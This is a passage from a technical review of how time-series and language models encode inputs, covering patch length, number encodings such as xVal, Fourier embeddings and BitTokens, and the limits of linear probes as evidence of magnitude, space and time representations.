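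Parroting fails when a series continues differently than it did after a similar earlier section. In one test, a wave grew and then shrank. Chronos matched the last readings to an early section and wrongly predicted that the wave would grow again. When the wave only shrank, Chronos had no growing section to copy and predicted the trend correctly.

Binning also changes how strongly large and small values influence the model. Chronos-Bolt uses a continuous embedding instead of bins, and it tends to turn readings near zero into short vectors and large readings into long ones. If a series has both large and small swings, the large ones can mask the small ones. Yu and colleagues tested this on 15 real datasets by shrinking half of each input series. As the difference in scale grew, Chronos-Bolt and two other continuous-embedding models, TimesFM and Moirai, got worse at forecasting the small patterns.

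Chronos handled these patterns better because its vector for a bin near zero can be as long as any other. This is a disadvantage when most readings are zero and only a few matter. In one such series, Chronos-Bolt forecast better because its short vectors made the zeros easy to ignore.

The forecasts also depend on the output format, as they do for numerals. Chronos predicts a probability for each bin, whereas Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM are trained to reduce numerical error. Given a series that jumped randomly between 0 and 1, TimesFM's forecasts moved towards the average and Chronos-Bolt's towards the median, while Chronos predicted 0 or 1. The comparison of embeddings isolates the effect of binning the input fairly well, but differences in the forecasts may come from either the input or the output format.

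### Which patch length forecasts best

Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026) trained encoder-only and decoder-only transformers with different patch lengths in *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*. In the encoder-only models, every patch can exchange information with every other, and the model predicts all future patches at once. The decoder-only models work like language models, predicting one patch at a time from earlier ones. All the models had about 255 million parameters and were trained for 100,000 steps on the same mix of data.

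The researchers tested the models on 97 forecasting tasks. The table shows results for models trained on inputs of 2,048 readings.

| Model | Patch lengths tested | Best overall | Best for longer forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 8 | 8 |
| Decoder-only | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 | 64 | 128 |

The encoder-only models became steadily less accurate as patches got longer. A patch length of 8 gave the lowest error in the median forecast on 57 tasks and in the predicted range of outcomes on 64 tasks. The decoder-only models were most accurate with a patch length of 64.

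One likely reason for the disagreement is that patch length also sets how many steps the decoder-only models predict at a time. To forecast 720 steps, such a model generates 45 patches of 16 steps but only 6 patches of 128. It feeds each prediction back in as input, so mistakes can accumulate. Encoder-only models avoid this problem by predicting the whole period in one pass. Input and output patches can also differ in length, as in the original TimesFM, which takes in patches of 32 steps and predicts patches of 128. Varying the two lengths separately in the decoder-only models would show whether longer patches help mainly because the model predicts more steps at a time.

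Patch length also changes the number of vectors a model processes. An input of 2,048 readings becomes 256 patches of 8 or 32 patches of 64. The model with shorter patches does more computation, which could improve its forecasts even if longer patches lose no useful detail. In the encoder-only models, shortening patches from 16 readings to 8 doubled the computation needed for training, for a fairly modest gain. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so those with longer patches did not get extra training to make up the difference in computation.

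Keeping the number of patches fixed creates another problem, because longer patches then cover more history, which is useful in itself. 64 patches cover 1,024 readings at a patch length of 16 and 4,096 at a length of 64. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, kept the patch length at 16 and increased the input from 2,048 to 8,192 readings. Their model's median-forecast error fell from 0.721 to 0.696, where 1 is the error of a forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle.

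An experiment therefore cannot change patch length while keeping both the number of patches and the input length fixed. Yehya and colleagues also trained encoder-only models on inputs of 1,024 and 4,096 readings. Models with shorter patches did better at every input length, and longer inputs helped at every patch length tested. They conclude that the number of patches does not by itself explain the results.

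Patch length can also change the training task. Wen and colleagues trained their model to fill in hidden patches. The error was 0.696 when they hid blocks of eight patches and 0.750 when they hid single patches, a larger difference than quadrupling the input made. But a block of eight patches covers 128 readings when the patch length is 16 and 512 when it is 64. Yehya and colleagues kept the hidden span constant by always hiding blocks of 128 readings.

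Some of these results are uncertain because the decoder-only model was trained only once with patches of 16 and twice with patches of 32. The encoder-only and decoder-only models also differed in how they rescaled the data and represented position, so attention may not be the only reason their results differed.

### Filling in missing readings

A model can forecast well without reproducing every reading, so forecasting tests may not reveal a loss of fine detail. In *Zeus*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that patches sacrifice this detail and hurt tasks such as filling in missing data. Their model, Zeus, starts with one token per reading, merges neighbouring tokens in stages, processes the shorter sequence and then expands it again. This requires 3.8 times less attention computation than processing single readings throughout.

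Zeus was much better at filling in missing readings than existing patch-based models that had no training on the test datasets. The table gives the mean squared error when individual readings were missing at random, averaged over four proportions of missing data. ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm2 are standard datasets of measurements from electricity transformers.

| Model | Input unit | Trained on the test dataset | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm2 |
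|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | One reading | No | 0.079 | 0.056 | 0.027 |
| PatchTST | Patch | Yes | 0.131 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| MOMENT | Patch | No | 0.382 | 0.166 | 0.103 |

PatchTST's results suggest that patches are only a small part of the problem, because it also uses them and its errors are much closer to those of Zeus than to those of MOMENT. The main difference is probably in training. MOMENT was trained to restore whole missing patches rather than isolated gaps, whereas PatchTST was trained on the task being tested. Fu and colleagues also attribute most of the patch-based models' difficulty to this mismatch between training and testing.

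Zeus's advantage in forecasting is small. On the 97 tasks that Yehya and colleagues used, Zeus had a median-forecast error of 0.693, compared with 0.698 for Chronos-2, a newer Amazon model that uses patches. This comparison shows that a patch-based model can forecast almost as well as one that starts from single readings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of patches because the models also differ in data and training.

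### Loops and frequencies in hidden states

Repeating signals produce loops in a patch embedding even before training. Suppose a patch starts at phase φ, now measured as an angle, of a sine wave with period p. Its readings are

x_j = sin(φ + 2πj/p) = sin φ · cos(2πj/p) + cos φ · sin(2πj/p), for j = 0 to 15.

Let c be the list of the 16 cosine values and s the list of the 16 sine values. A linear embedding Wx + b then gives

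h = b + sin φ · Wc + cos φ · Ws.

As the starting phase φ changes, h normally moves around an ellipse centred on b. The wave of period 16 stays at one point on its ellipse because every patch starts at the same phase. The wave of period 24 cycles through three points, and the wave of period 17 moves backwards through 17 points. This last loop takes 272 steps, so a researcher could mistakenly conclude that the model tracks a 272-step cycle in the data, when the loop reflects the starting phase of a 17-step wave. Changing the patch length would change the apparent cycle without changing the series.

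The same formula shows why a linear probe may fail to find a wave's frequency. If the starting phase is equally likely to be any value, the average embedding is b for every frequency. When all classes have the same average embedding, a trained linear probe does no better than chance, as *Convergent Evolution* shows for numbers. The probe would fail here even if W were reversible, so that the embedding preserved every reading.

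Detecting a frequency regardless of phase requires a nonlinear calculation, such as

(Σ x_j cos ωj)² + (Σ x_j sin ωj)²,

where ω is the frequency being tested. Squaring stops opposite phases from cancelling each other out. The strength of random noise also depends on squared values. A trend is different, because the slope of the best-fitting line is a weighted sum of the readings, which a linear probe can recover exactly from a reversible embedding.

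A probe on the patch embeddings will therefore detect trends more easily than frequencies, whatever the model has learned. Later layers can compute the squares and make frequency easier to read. A fair test would compare linear and nonlinear probes at each layer and vary the starting phase of every wave. If all the waves started at the same phase, the linear probe might succeed by matching a few fixed shapes.

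Sparse autoencoders could also be misleading, because they might split a continuous loop of phases among several features, as happened with Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count. Moving the patch boundaries would then activate different features for the same data.

Studies provide some evidence about later layers, but most of it is descriptive. In Zeus, Fu and colleagues plotted the lengths of the hidden vectors for one series. At the finest scale, the lengths changed at sharp dips in the data. At the middle scale they formed regular stripes, and at the coarsest scale they changed when the overall pattern did. This suggests that different scales track different properties, but one example isn't enough to establish what each scale represents or whether the output depends on it. Yu and colleagues' test is stronger evidence because they changed the computation by blocking Chronos-Bolt's special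 token, and the periodic pattern improved.

### Moving the patch grid on an image

Image patches have the same alignment problem in two dimensions. Vertical stripes that repeat every 16 pixels look identical in every 16-pixel patch, while stripes that repeat every 17 pixels appear to drift from one patch to the next.

The grid's position also affects the features at a fixed point in an image. With 16-pixel-wide patches and columns numbered from 0, the third patch in a row covers columns 32 to 47, so it contains a point in column 34. If the grid moves four pixels to the right, the patch containing that point covers columns 20 to 35. The two patches share only four of their 16 columns, so the new patch's vector describes mostly different surroundings. The point is also now near the right edge of its patch instead of the left.

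A pixel's column can be written as 16q + r, where q is the number of patches to its left and r is its place within its own patch, just as a numeral can be split into thousands and a remainder. A vision transformer, which reads images as patches, typically adds a vector for the patch's place in the grid to the patch's content. This vector supplies q and the patch's row number. The pixel's place within the patch affects only which column of the embedding matrix W multiplies the pixel's value.

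Without position vectors, attention would treat the patches as an unordered collection. Many vision transformers learn one position vector for each place in the grid. In a grid 14 patches wide, patch 15 lies directly below patch 1, but nothing in their numbers or initial position vectors indicates this. "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words", the 2020 Google paper that introduced the vision transformer, reported that the model learned the layout from images. Nearby patches ended up with similar position vectors, as did patches in the same row or column.

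Position vectors help the model relate patches to each other but cannot remove the effect of the grid. If an object moves by exactly 16 pixels, its patches contain the same values as before and only their position vectors change. If it moves by four pixels, the values in the patches change too, as they do when a time series shifts by one hour.

One remedy is to run the model several times with the patch grid shifted each time, align the features with the original image and average them at each point. A 16-by-16 patch allows 256 grid positions. Averaging over all of them removes the effect of where the grid starts, except near the edges of the image, because any starting position produces the same 256 grids. Shifting the grid in steps of four pixels takes only 16 runs, but the average can still change if the grid starts one pixel further along.

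Averaging takes more computation and loses some spatial detail. The 256 patches that can contain a given pixel together cover 31 by 31 pixels, so the averaged feature draws on more of the surroundings than a single patch does. Averaging also leaves the model unchanged, so each run still processes an image cut along one grid. Researchers can compare the separate runs to test whether a feature describes an object. If the feature at a fixed point changes when only the grid moves, it partly describes the grid.

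## Number encodings that avoid splitting

If models handle numbers poorly because tokenizers split them, encoding each number as a single vector that preserves its value should fix the problem. Researchers have built several such encodings, but their results are an imperfect test of this explanation because most of the encodings also change how the model outputs numbers.

A vocabulary with an entry for every number would also prevent splitting, but the model would have to learn from data how the entries relate. In *Convergent Evolution*, the models that did addition with single-token numbers did not reliably develop periodic structure. The newer encodings calculate each vector from the number itself, so the vectors for 153 and 154 are related before training starts.

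### How 37.5 becomes a vector

The simplest method, *xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023), replaces every number in a text with the same placeholder token and multiplies that token's learned vector, u, by the number. So 37.5 becomes 37.5u, and 75 becomes a vector twice as long in the same direction. To write a number, the model predicts the placeholder and a separate output layer supplies the value.

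This method works only for a narrow range of values, because transformers rescale their hidden states to a standard length. Suppose u has length 1 and the model adds another vector of length 1 at right angles to it, such as one for position. After rescaling to length 1, the coordinate along u is

x / √(1 + x²).

The coordinate is 0.45 for x = 0.5 and 0.83 for x = 1.5, but the coordinates for 37.5 and 38.5 differ by only 0.00002. Numbers therefore have to be scaled down to between about −5 and 5 first.

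*FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Fourier number embeddings, which use circles like those found in trained models, with one circle per decimal place. For 37.5, the circles have periods of 1, 10 and 100. Dividing by these periods leaves remainders of 0.5, 7.5 and 37.5, which give angles of 180°, 270° and 135°. To write a number, the model produces a pair of coordinates for each digit and picks the digit from 0 to 9 whose point on a circle matches best. It can therefore produce all three digits of 37.5 in a single step.

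Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, use the 64 bits in which computers usually store such numbers. In binary, 37.5 is 100101.1, or 1.001011 × 2⁵. The format has three parts:

- **Sign:** 0, for a positive number.
- **Exponent:** 10000000100, which is 5 plus a fixed offset of 1,023.
- **Significand:** 001011 followed by 46 zeros, which are the digits after the binary point.

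BitTokens turn each of a number's 64 bits into a coordinate of −1 or 1. They add another 64 coordinates for the number's reciprocal (for 37.5, this is 1/37.5) to make division easier. At the output, the model predicts all the bits of the answer at once.

In January 2026, Dutulescu and colleagues published a value-aware scheme that keeps a number's ordinary tokens and puts an extra one in front of them. The number 37.5 becomes a value token followed by 3, 7, a decimal point and 5. A small network calculates the value token's vector from the digits, the sign and the number of digits before and after the point. When the model writes a number, it first estimates this vector from its hidden state, then writes the digits one at a time.

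### A comparison on long numbers

Kreitner and colleagues trained models with 117 million parameters on up to 10 billion tokens of web text and number problems, using five number encoding schemes. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged in size from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Most scores in the table are roughly the share of 15 digits a model gets right before its first error, so 0.2 means the first three digits are right.

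| Scheme | Addition | Multiplication | Multiplication, exactly right | Division | Mean of a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens (up to three digits) | 0.954 | 0.450 | 29.0% | 0.522 | 0.976 |
| Single digits | 0.974 | 0.893 | 78.4% | 0.681 | 0.965 |
| xVal | 0.092 | 0.094 | 3.0% | 0.093 | 0.060 |
| Fourier embeddings | 0.809 | 0.300 | 16.4% | 0.275 | 0.444 |
| BitTokens | 0.989 | 0.991 | 97.8% | 0.989 | 0.534 |

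The models in the last column trained only on that task, while the others learned several tasks at once.

These results do not support the claim that splitting numbers is the main problem. xVal and Fourier embeddings keep each number whole, yet both did worse than single-digit tokenization, which splits numbers the most. When each model trained on only one task, single-digit tokenization scored 1.000 on addition and 0.964 on multiplication, compared with 0.998 and 0.985 for BitTokens. With enough training, a small model can therefore handle split numbers almost as well as whole ones.

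BitTokens' lead in multiplication also depended on the order of training. Each model started with easy problems and moved on to harder ones as it improved. Without this ordering, BitTokens scored 0.385 and single-digit tokenization scored 0.484.

Kreitner and colleagues were testing their own encoding in this comparison, and they had to compress the numbers logarithmically to fit xVal's range. Zhou and colleagues, who also tested their own encoding, got a different result. With their Fourier embeddings, a model solved 98.56 per cent of multiplications exactly, compared with 81.21 per cent with single-digit tokens. But these problems used whole numbers of at most four digits, so the two studies suggest that Fourier embeddings can help models multiply short numbers but not long ones.

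Splitting numbers into tokens can itself cause errors. Golkar and colleagues trained a model to fill in hidden numbers that varied in token count. Most numbers between 0.01 and 0.1 took four or five tokens, while most between 0.1 and 1 took two or three. The model learned to use the count of hidden tokens as a clue to a number's size, so it wrongly predicted that the few small numbers with only two tokens, such as 0.030, were larger than 0.1.

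### Circles for addition, bits for multiplication

Fourier embeddings suit addition because adding numbers corresponds to adding their angles, as on the circles in trained models. But each digit needs its own position on each circle. When Zhou and colleagues used periods based on 5 instead of 10, accuracy on addition fell from 100 to less than 2 per cent because digits such as 2 and 7 shared a position.

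Multiplication has no such shortcut. On the circle with period 10, 7.5 and 17.5 share a position, but multiplying them by 0.5 gives 3.75 and 8.75, which are on opposite sides of the circle. The position of a product on one circle can therefore depend on the positions of its factors on other circles. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network has to recover the digits from the circles, multiply them, handle the carries and convert the result back into angles. Their proof is strong evidence that this is difficult, but the results on short numbers show that a network can learn it.

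Encoding numbers as logarithms would turn multiplication into addition but make addition hard. Kreitner and colleagues tried giving models both ordinary and logarithmic circles and a way to choose between them, but could not get this to work.

BitTokens give the model each bit separately, and multiplying two bits is simple because the result is 1 only if both are 1. Switching the encoding from base 2 to base 10, which still keeps the digits separate, lowered its multiplication score from about 0.99 to 0.526. Removing the reciprocal from the encoding lowered the score of a model trained only on division from 0.995 to 0.351. Each number was still a single token after both changes, so the form of the encoding caused the drops.

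Even BitTokens did badly at calculating the mean of a list, probably because the model must finish the calculation in one pass through its layers, while a model that writes one digit at a time gets a new pass for each digit. The single-token encodings change both input and output, so the comparison does not measure how well a model would do if it read whole numbers and wrote digits.

The output format may also explain an odd result for Fourier embeddings. A model using them scored 99.7 per cent on choosing which interval contains a number, where it answers with a letter, but only 57.4 per cent on sorting, where it has to write the numbers out. It could evidently compare numbers, so its difficulty may have been in reproducing them.

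### Keeping the digits separate

Digit-position embeddings leave numbers split but mark each digit's place. In McLeish, Bansal and colleagues' *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), each digit is its own token, and the model reads and writes numbers with the units digit first, so 375 + 42 becomes 573 + 24. The 5 and the 2 both get the vector for position 1, and the 7 and the 4 both get the vector for position 2. This lets the model line up the columns without counting digits.

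With these embeddings, called Abacus embeddings, small transformers trained on numbers of up to 20 digits added 100-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Each training run took one day on a single graphics processor. Changes to the architecture, such as reusing the same layers several times, raised average accuracy on problems longer than those in training from 92.9 to 99.1 per cent.

A model cannot use a position it has never encountered, so training starts numbering the digits at a random point between 1 and 100. The digits of a three-digit number might have positions 58, 59 and 60. This trains the model on high positions without requiring long numbers.

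These results suggest that splitting does not cause the errors in long addition, because the numbers remained fully split. The missing information was place value, and right-to-left grouping also supplies some of it. In *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, Chetverina (2026) proposes also labelling each group, so that 1234567 becomes 1m|234k|567, but has not tested the idea.

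A number written as separate digits can also be any length, whereas a 64-bit floating-point number holds only 15 to 17 significant digits. To encode longer numbers, Zhou and colleagues cut them into groups of five digits and joined the groups' circular encodings into one vector, so each number is still a single token. An eight-layer model using this method averaged 97.42 per cent accuracy on additions of up to 60 digits.

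The value-aware scheme produced smaller gains. Dutulescu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on numbers of up to seven digits, using single-digit tokens. Adding the value token raised overall accuracy from 68.7 to 72.4 per cent and accuracy on multiplication from 24.5 to 36.7 per cent, but accuracy on remainders fell from 7.6 to 5.1 per cent. Training took twice as much computation, because each example needed one pass to estimate the value vector and another to use the estimate.

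NumeroLogic, a much simpler method, did better on multiplication, reaching 54.5 per cent. It has the model write the number of digits in the answer before the answer itself. However, it solved fewer than 1 per cent of whole-number divisions and was less accurate overall than an unmodified model. Knowing an answer's length may help with multiplication, but a digit count cannot generally replace the value.

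An encoding can also represent both a number's exact digits and its size. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* describes an encoding that combines circles with periods from 0.001 to 10¹², a term based on log₁₀(|x| + 1) and a vector for the sign. This encoding can replace a number's tokens or supplement them.

### Exact values and smooth ones

In xVal, a small change in a number makes a small change in its vector, which is useful for scientific data. Golkar and colleagues trained 43.5-million-parameter models to infer properties of simulated planetary orbits. In training, the size of one orbit was either exactly 1 or more than 1.16. On sizes between 1 and 1.16, xVal's error was about 1/25 that of the best text-based encoding. Three of the four text-based encodings only predicted sizes that had appeared in training.

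The same smoothness makes exact copying difficult. In another test, models had to look up numbers between −3 and 3 in a short dictionary. The alternative encoding, FP15, has a separate vocabulary entry for each combination of sign, three digits and exponent.

| Encoding | Vocabulary entries for numbers | Mean squared error | Correct to three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVal | 1 | 0.003 | 6% |
| FP15 | 28,800 | 0.007 | 99.9% |

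xVal and FP15 both use one token per number. With xVal, the model's answers were nearly always close but rarely exact, while with FP15 they were almost always exact but the rare errors were large. xVal's small errors may be harmless in a temperature forecast but not in a bank balance.

Predicting a single value also hides uncertainty. For example, when a series jumped between 0 and 1, TimesFM's forecasts moved towards the average. Golkar and colleagues suspect that the hidden uncertainty is partly why xVal estimated the planets' masses poorly, and suggest predicting a mixture of possible values instead.

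BitTokens represent numbers exactly, but numbers close in value can have very different bits. In Kreitner and colleagues' simplified example, the right answer is 7, or 0111 in binary. An answer of 8 (1000) has four wrong bits, while an answer of 3 (0011) has one. Training therefore penalises 8 more than 3, although 8 is closer to 7. Decimal digits have the same problem, since 1999 and 2000 differ in all four digits.

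### Identifiers and mixed text

Some numerals are identifiers rather than quantities, so replacing every numeral with a single value does not work well. Jeon and Hwang (2026), in *ANI*, give the example "Room 505 has a capacity of 10", where only the 10 is a quantity. Their method keeps the ordinary tokens and adds a Fourier embedding to the hidden state at a number's last token. A small network determines from the context whether to add it. In Qwen3-8B, they apply this method at layer 24, where a linear probe best distinguished quantities from identifiers.

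The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH) and on a broad test of knowledge (MMLU).

| Version of Qwen3-8B | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.28 | 73.75 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.18 | 72.24 |
| Fine-tuned with Fourier embeddings | 55.08 | 72.30 |
| Fine-tuned with xVal | 58.32 | 72.50 |
| Fine-tuned with ANI | 58.76 | 72.67 |

Jeon and Hwang report a gain of 9.5 points over the original model, but only 3.6 over ordinary fine-tuning. They also argue that replacing every number with its value erases the meaning of identifiers. The MMLU scores provide little evidence of this, since all the fine-tuned versions score within half a point of each other, but MMLU isn't designed to test identifiers. xVal did well on MATH despite failing almost completely on 15-digit arithmetic, which suggests that exact calculation with long numbers matters little on that benchmark.

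Replacing numbers also requires software to find them in the text, and this software determines where each number begins and ends. Kreitner and colleagues' published search pattern would split the date 2025-03-12 into four numbers: 2025, −0, 3 and −12. The identifier 007 would become 0, 0 and 7, and 37.50 would lose its final zero, which could matter in a price or a measurement. Kreitner and colleagues acknowledge that a production model would need better ways to recognise numbers and choose how to write them, and they suggest separate tokens for whole numbers and decimals.

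### Deployed models and bytes

No large deployed language model is known to use any of these encodings. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and all of them use ordinary subword, three-digit or single-digit tokens. The 2026 models whose tokenizers are documented do too. Developers do not always disclose how their models read numbers, so exceptions are possible. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) describes a more limited use, in which a recommender system gives a language model product prices as Fourier-encoded vectors. The model does not have to write exact numbers, which is harder than reading them.

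The argument for single-token encodings now depends as much on saving tokens as on accuracy. In Kreitner and colleagues' comparison, a multiplication took about 50 tokens with single-digit tokens and 8 with BitTokens, including the answer. The leading models they tested often used thousands of tokens of written reasoning for one long multiplication. But a model can also save tokens by using a calculator, and the largest model trained with BitTokens so far is tiny by current standards.

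Byte-level models, by contrast, have no learned vocabulary of longer tokens, so they read 37.5 as four bytes, one for each character. This splits the number just as single-digit tokens would, so the model still has to work out place value. The digits used in much Arabic text take two bytes each, so even a single digit is split.

Reading bytes also makes sequences longer, so some models group the bytes into patches. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (2024) starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. The digits of an unfamiliar number are often hard to predict, so patch boundaries can fall inside the number and can move when the surrounding text changes.

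## What a probe result shows about a quantity concept

Encodings such as BitTokens put a number's value into its vector by design. In an ordinary language model, researchers have to find out whether the hidden states represent the value, and they usually start by training a probe. The argument from a successful probe to a claim such as "this model represents magnitude" often has four steps:

1. A probe predicts the value from the hidden states.
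2. The hidden states therefore encode the value.
3. The model therefore represents the quantity itself, and not only the numeral.
4. The model therefore uses this representation to produce its answers.

### Few values and many weights

A linear probe with more weights than training examples can almost always fit those examples exactly, whatever the target values are. Cacioli's probe for log-magnitude had thousands of weights and only 26 numbers to fit, so it would have fitted 26 random values just as well.

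Testing on held-out data helps more when the test numbers never appear in training. Suppose each number appears in ten sentences and nine of them are used for training. The probe can then succeed on the tenth sentence containing 37 by identifying the number and outputting the value it learned for it. Holding out all ten sentences containing 37 prevents this.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can rely on memorization. It compares a probe's accuracy at identifying parts of speech with its accuracy on a control task. In the control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the language model ELMo, a linear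 probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have memorized most of the answers on the real task.

For continuous quantities, researchers can shuffle the values among the inputs. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, did this ten times for geographic probes and reported

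1 − (error on the real values) / (average error on the shuffled values).

A result of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe did no better than on shuffled values.

A probe can have low selectivity even when the hidden state contains the real information, because a hidden state that identifies every number exactly also lets the probe learn a random value for each. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, even though the paper's other tests suggested that the probe did little learning of its own.

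A control can also target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state, when copied into another run, leads to the right answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. A similar control for numbers would shuffle values only among numerals of the same length. This would be useful for probes like those of Zhu and colleagues, since digit count alone explained about 99 per cent of the variance in their targets.

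### Adding up digits

A probe can recover a value exactly from a hidden state that has no direction for magnitude. Suppose the state for a three-digit numeral contains the hundreds digit a, the tens digit b and the units digit c in three separate coordinates. A linear probe with weights 100, 10 and 1 computes

100a + 10b + c,

which for 482 is 400 + 80 + 2. Its R² is 1, but the states are not arranged by size. The state for 199 is (1, 9, 9), which is 12.8 units from the state for 200 and only 8 units from the state for 999.

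A probe can recover a number's value even when the model's states don't represent the order of the digits. Suppose the states represent a three-digit number with ten on/off coordinates for each place, one for each digit. A 4 is then no closer to a 5 than to a 9. The probe can still recover the number by giving the hundreds coordinates the weights 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900, and doing the same on a smaller scale for the tens and units. It gets the order entirely from the values that researchers supply in training.

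This second probe passes the tests described so far. After training on 800 of the numbers from 0 to 999, it predicts the other 200 exactly, provided the training numbers include every digit in every place. It also has high selectivity, because 30 weights cannot fit 1,000 random values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. The states in this example encode the value, but only through the digits.

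Holding out a whole block of numbers can distinguish a number line from a code with a separate coordinate for each digit in each place. If training leaves out 700 to 799, a probe on the digit code learns nothing about the coordinate for a 7 in the hundreds place. A standard regularized fit treats that 7 as an average digit and predicts about 472 for 750, whereas a probe on an evenly spaced number line would predict 750. The test would not detect the simpler digit code with three coordinates, because each coordinate there is a numeric scale for one place, so the probe could still predict 750.

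Probes that predict logarithms have an even easier shortcut. The first digit alone explains about 98 per cent of the variance in the logarithms of the numbers from 100 to 999.

The best reply is that step 2 requires only that the states encode the value, and digits in their proper places do encode it. When a numeral spans several tokens, the model also has to gather those digits from different tokens. *Convergent Evolution* tested numbers up to 999,999 that the tokenizer splits into two or three tokens. Probes on the last token's state could separate the numbers by their last four digits, although that token contains at most three. Step 2 is therefore sound if "encode" means that a linear formula can recover the value, but it doesn't establish that the states have a magnitude direction.

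Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to measure how much a probe's score adds to what the input text already reveals. The floor is the score that simple features of the text achieve without the model, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the range between them that the probe recovers is

U = (R²_probe − R²_floor) / (R²_ceiling − R²_floor).

When the input is a numeral and the simple features include each digit's place, the floor and the ceiling are both 1, so no probe score can show that the model represents anything beyond the digits. Garg found a similar problem in two published sets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. Simple text features alone identified the true statements with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy.

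### The same number in another notation

Step 3 requires inputs that express the same quantity with different digits and tokens. One test trains a probe on one notation and applies it to another. In Yuchi and colleagues' test of Mistral 7B, a probe trained on ordinary numerals such as 580 transferred poorly to scientific notation such as 5.7 × 10². Transfer in the other direction was worse, with an R² of 0.34.

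A single probe trained on both notations predicted magnitude almost perfectly for each, but this does not prove that the notations share a direction. If each notation has its own magnitude direction and the other notation doesn't vary along it, a probe can add the two directions and work for both. The high score also depended on using a fixed prompt, where the median error was 2.3 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for numbers in scientific papers.

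Two formats can share a structure even when directions found in one transfer poorly to the other. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions as text or as images, so that 52 could be the answer to a typed 17 + 35 or to a picture of 91 − 39. The images contain no digit tokens. For each combination of format and operation, the researchers found 22 directions in a late layer that control the answer. When the operation stayed the same, directions found in one format recovered only 53.2 per cent of the effect in the other. After a single rotation and rescaling, they recovered 91.4 per cent on problems not used to fit the rotation, while random rotations failed.

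The numbers therefore have nearly the same relative positions in both formats, but the arrangement points in a different direction. A probe trained on text could fail on images for this reason alone. The shared arrangement is stronger evidence for step 3 than a probe result on numerals, because it does not depend on how the input was split into tokens or patches.

Another test is whether a probe trained on "37" also works on "thirty-seven". If it does, shared characters cannot explain its success. But English number words are also decimal, and a model could convert them to digits internally, much as Llama 3.1 treats August as 8. Expressions such as "three dozen", or numerals in another base, would separate quantity from decimal digits more clearly.

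Researchers can split the same characters into different tokens, for example by giving a model 12345 as both 12|345 and 123|45. A probe that works on one version and fails on the other depends on token boundaries. The failure would not show which version the model normally handles, so the comparison should include the model's usual tokenization.

### Places and dates without numerals

A name such as "Cleopatra" contains no digits from which a probe could calculate a date. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama 2's hidden states at the last token of a name or headline. The probes predicted the coordinates of places, the years historical figures died, and the dates of artworks and news headlines.

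Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own result that has the same form as the digit probe case. A model might have one feature for each country and no map. A probe could then give each country's feature a weight equal to that country's latitude and place every city at the centre of its country. The probe would have learned the geography from its training labels.

They tested this by holding out whole countries, states, boroughs, centuries, decades or years. The table shows their results for the 70-billion-parameter model alongside Garg's baselines, which use only short letter strings from the names. An item's error is the share of items whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is, so random guessing gives 0.5.

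| Dataset | R² from spelling | R² from probe | Share of remaining range | Usual error | Error with block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.16 | 0.89 | 86% | 0.105 | 0.122 |
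| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 54% | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The evidence for a map of the world is good but incomplete. The probes' error more than doubled for countries left out of their training, although it stayed far below chance. They usually put these countries in the right direction relative to others but not at the right coordinates. For New York City, the spelling of a place's name predicts its location about as well as the probe does, partly because some names include a borough or a number.

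Probes for dates generalize better. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures hardly changed the error, which is hard to explain if the model has only a separate feature for each century, though Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a hierarchy of features crossing those boundaries could still produce the result. These probes therefore support step 3 more strongly than probes on numerals do, but they concern facts about named things, so they do not show that the model represents the numeral 1912 in the same way.

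Gurnee and Tegmark also provide some evidence for step 4. They found a neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activity tracks release dates, and fixed that activity at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a work was written. This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. These three examples show that the neuron can affect an answer, but not how much the model ordinarily relies on it.

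### Comparisons that probes get right and models get wrong

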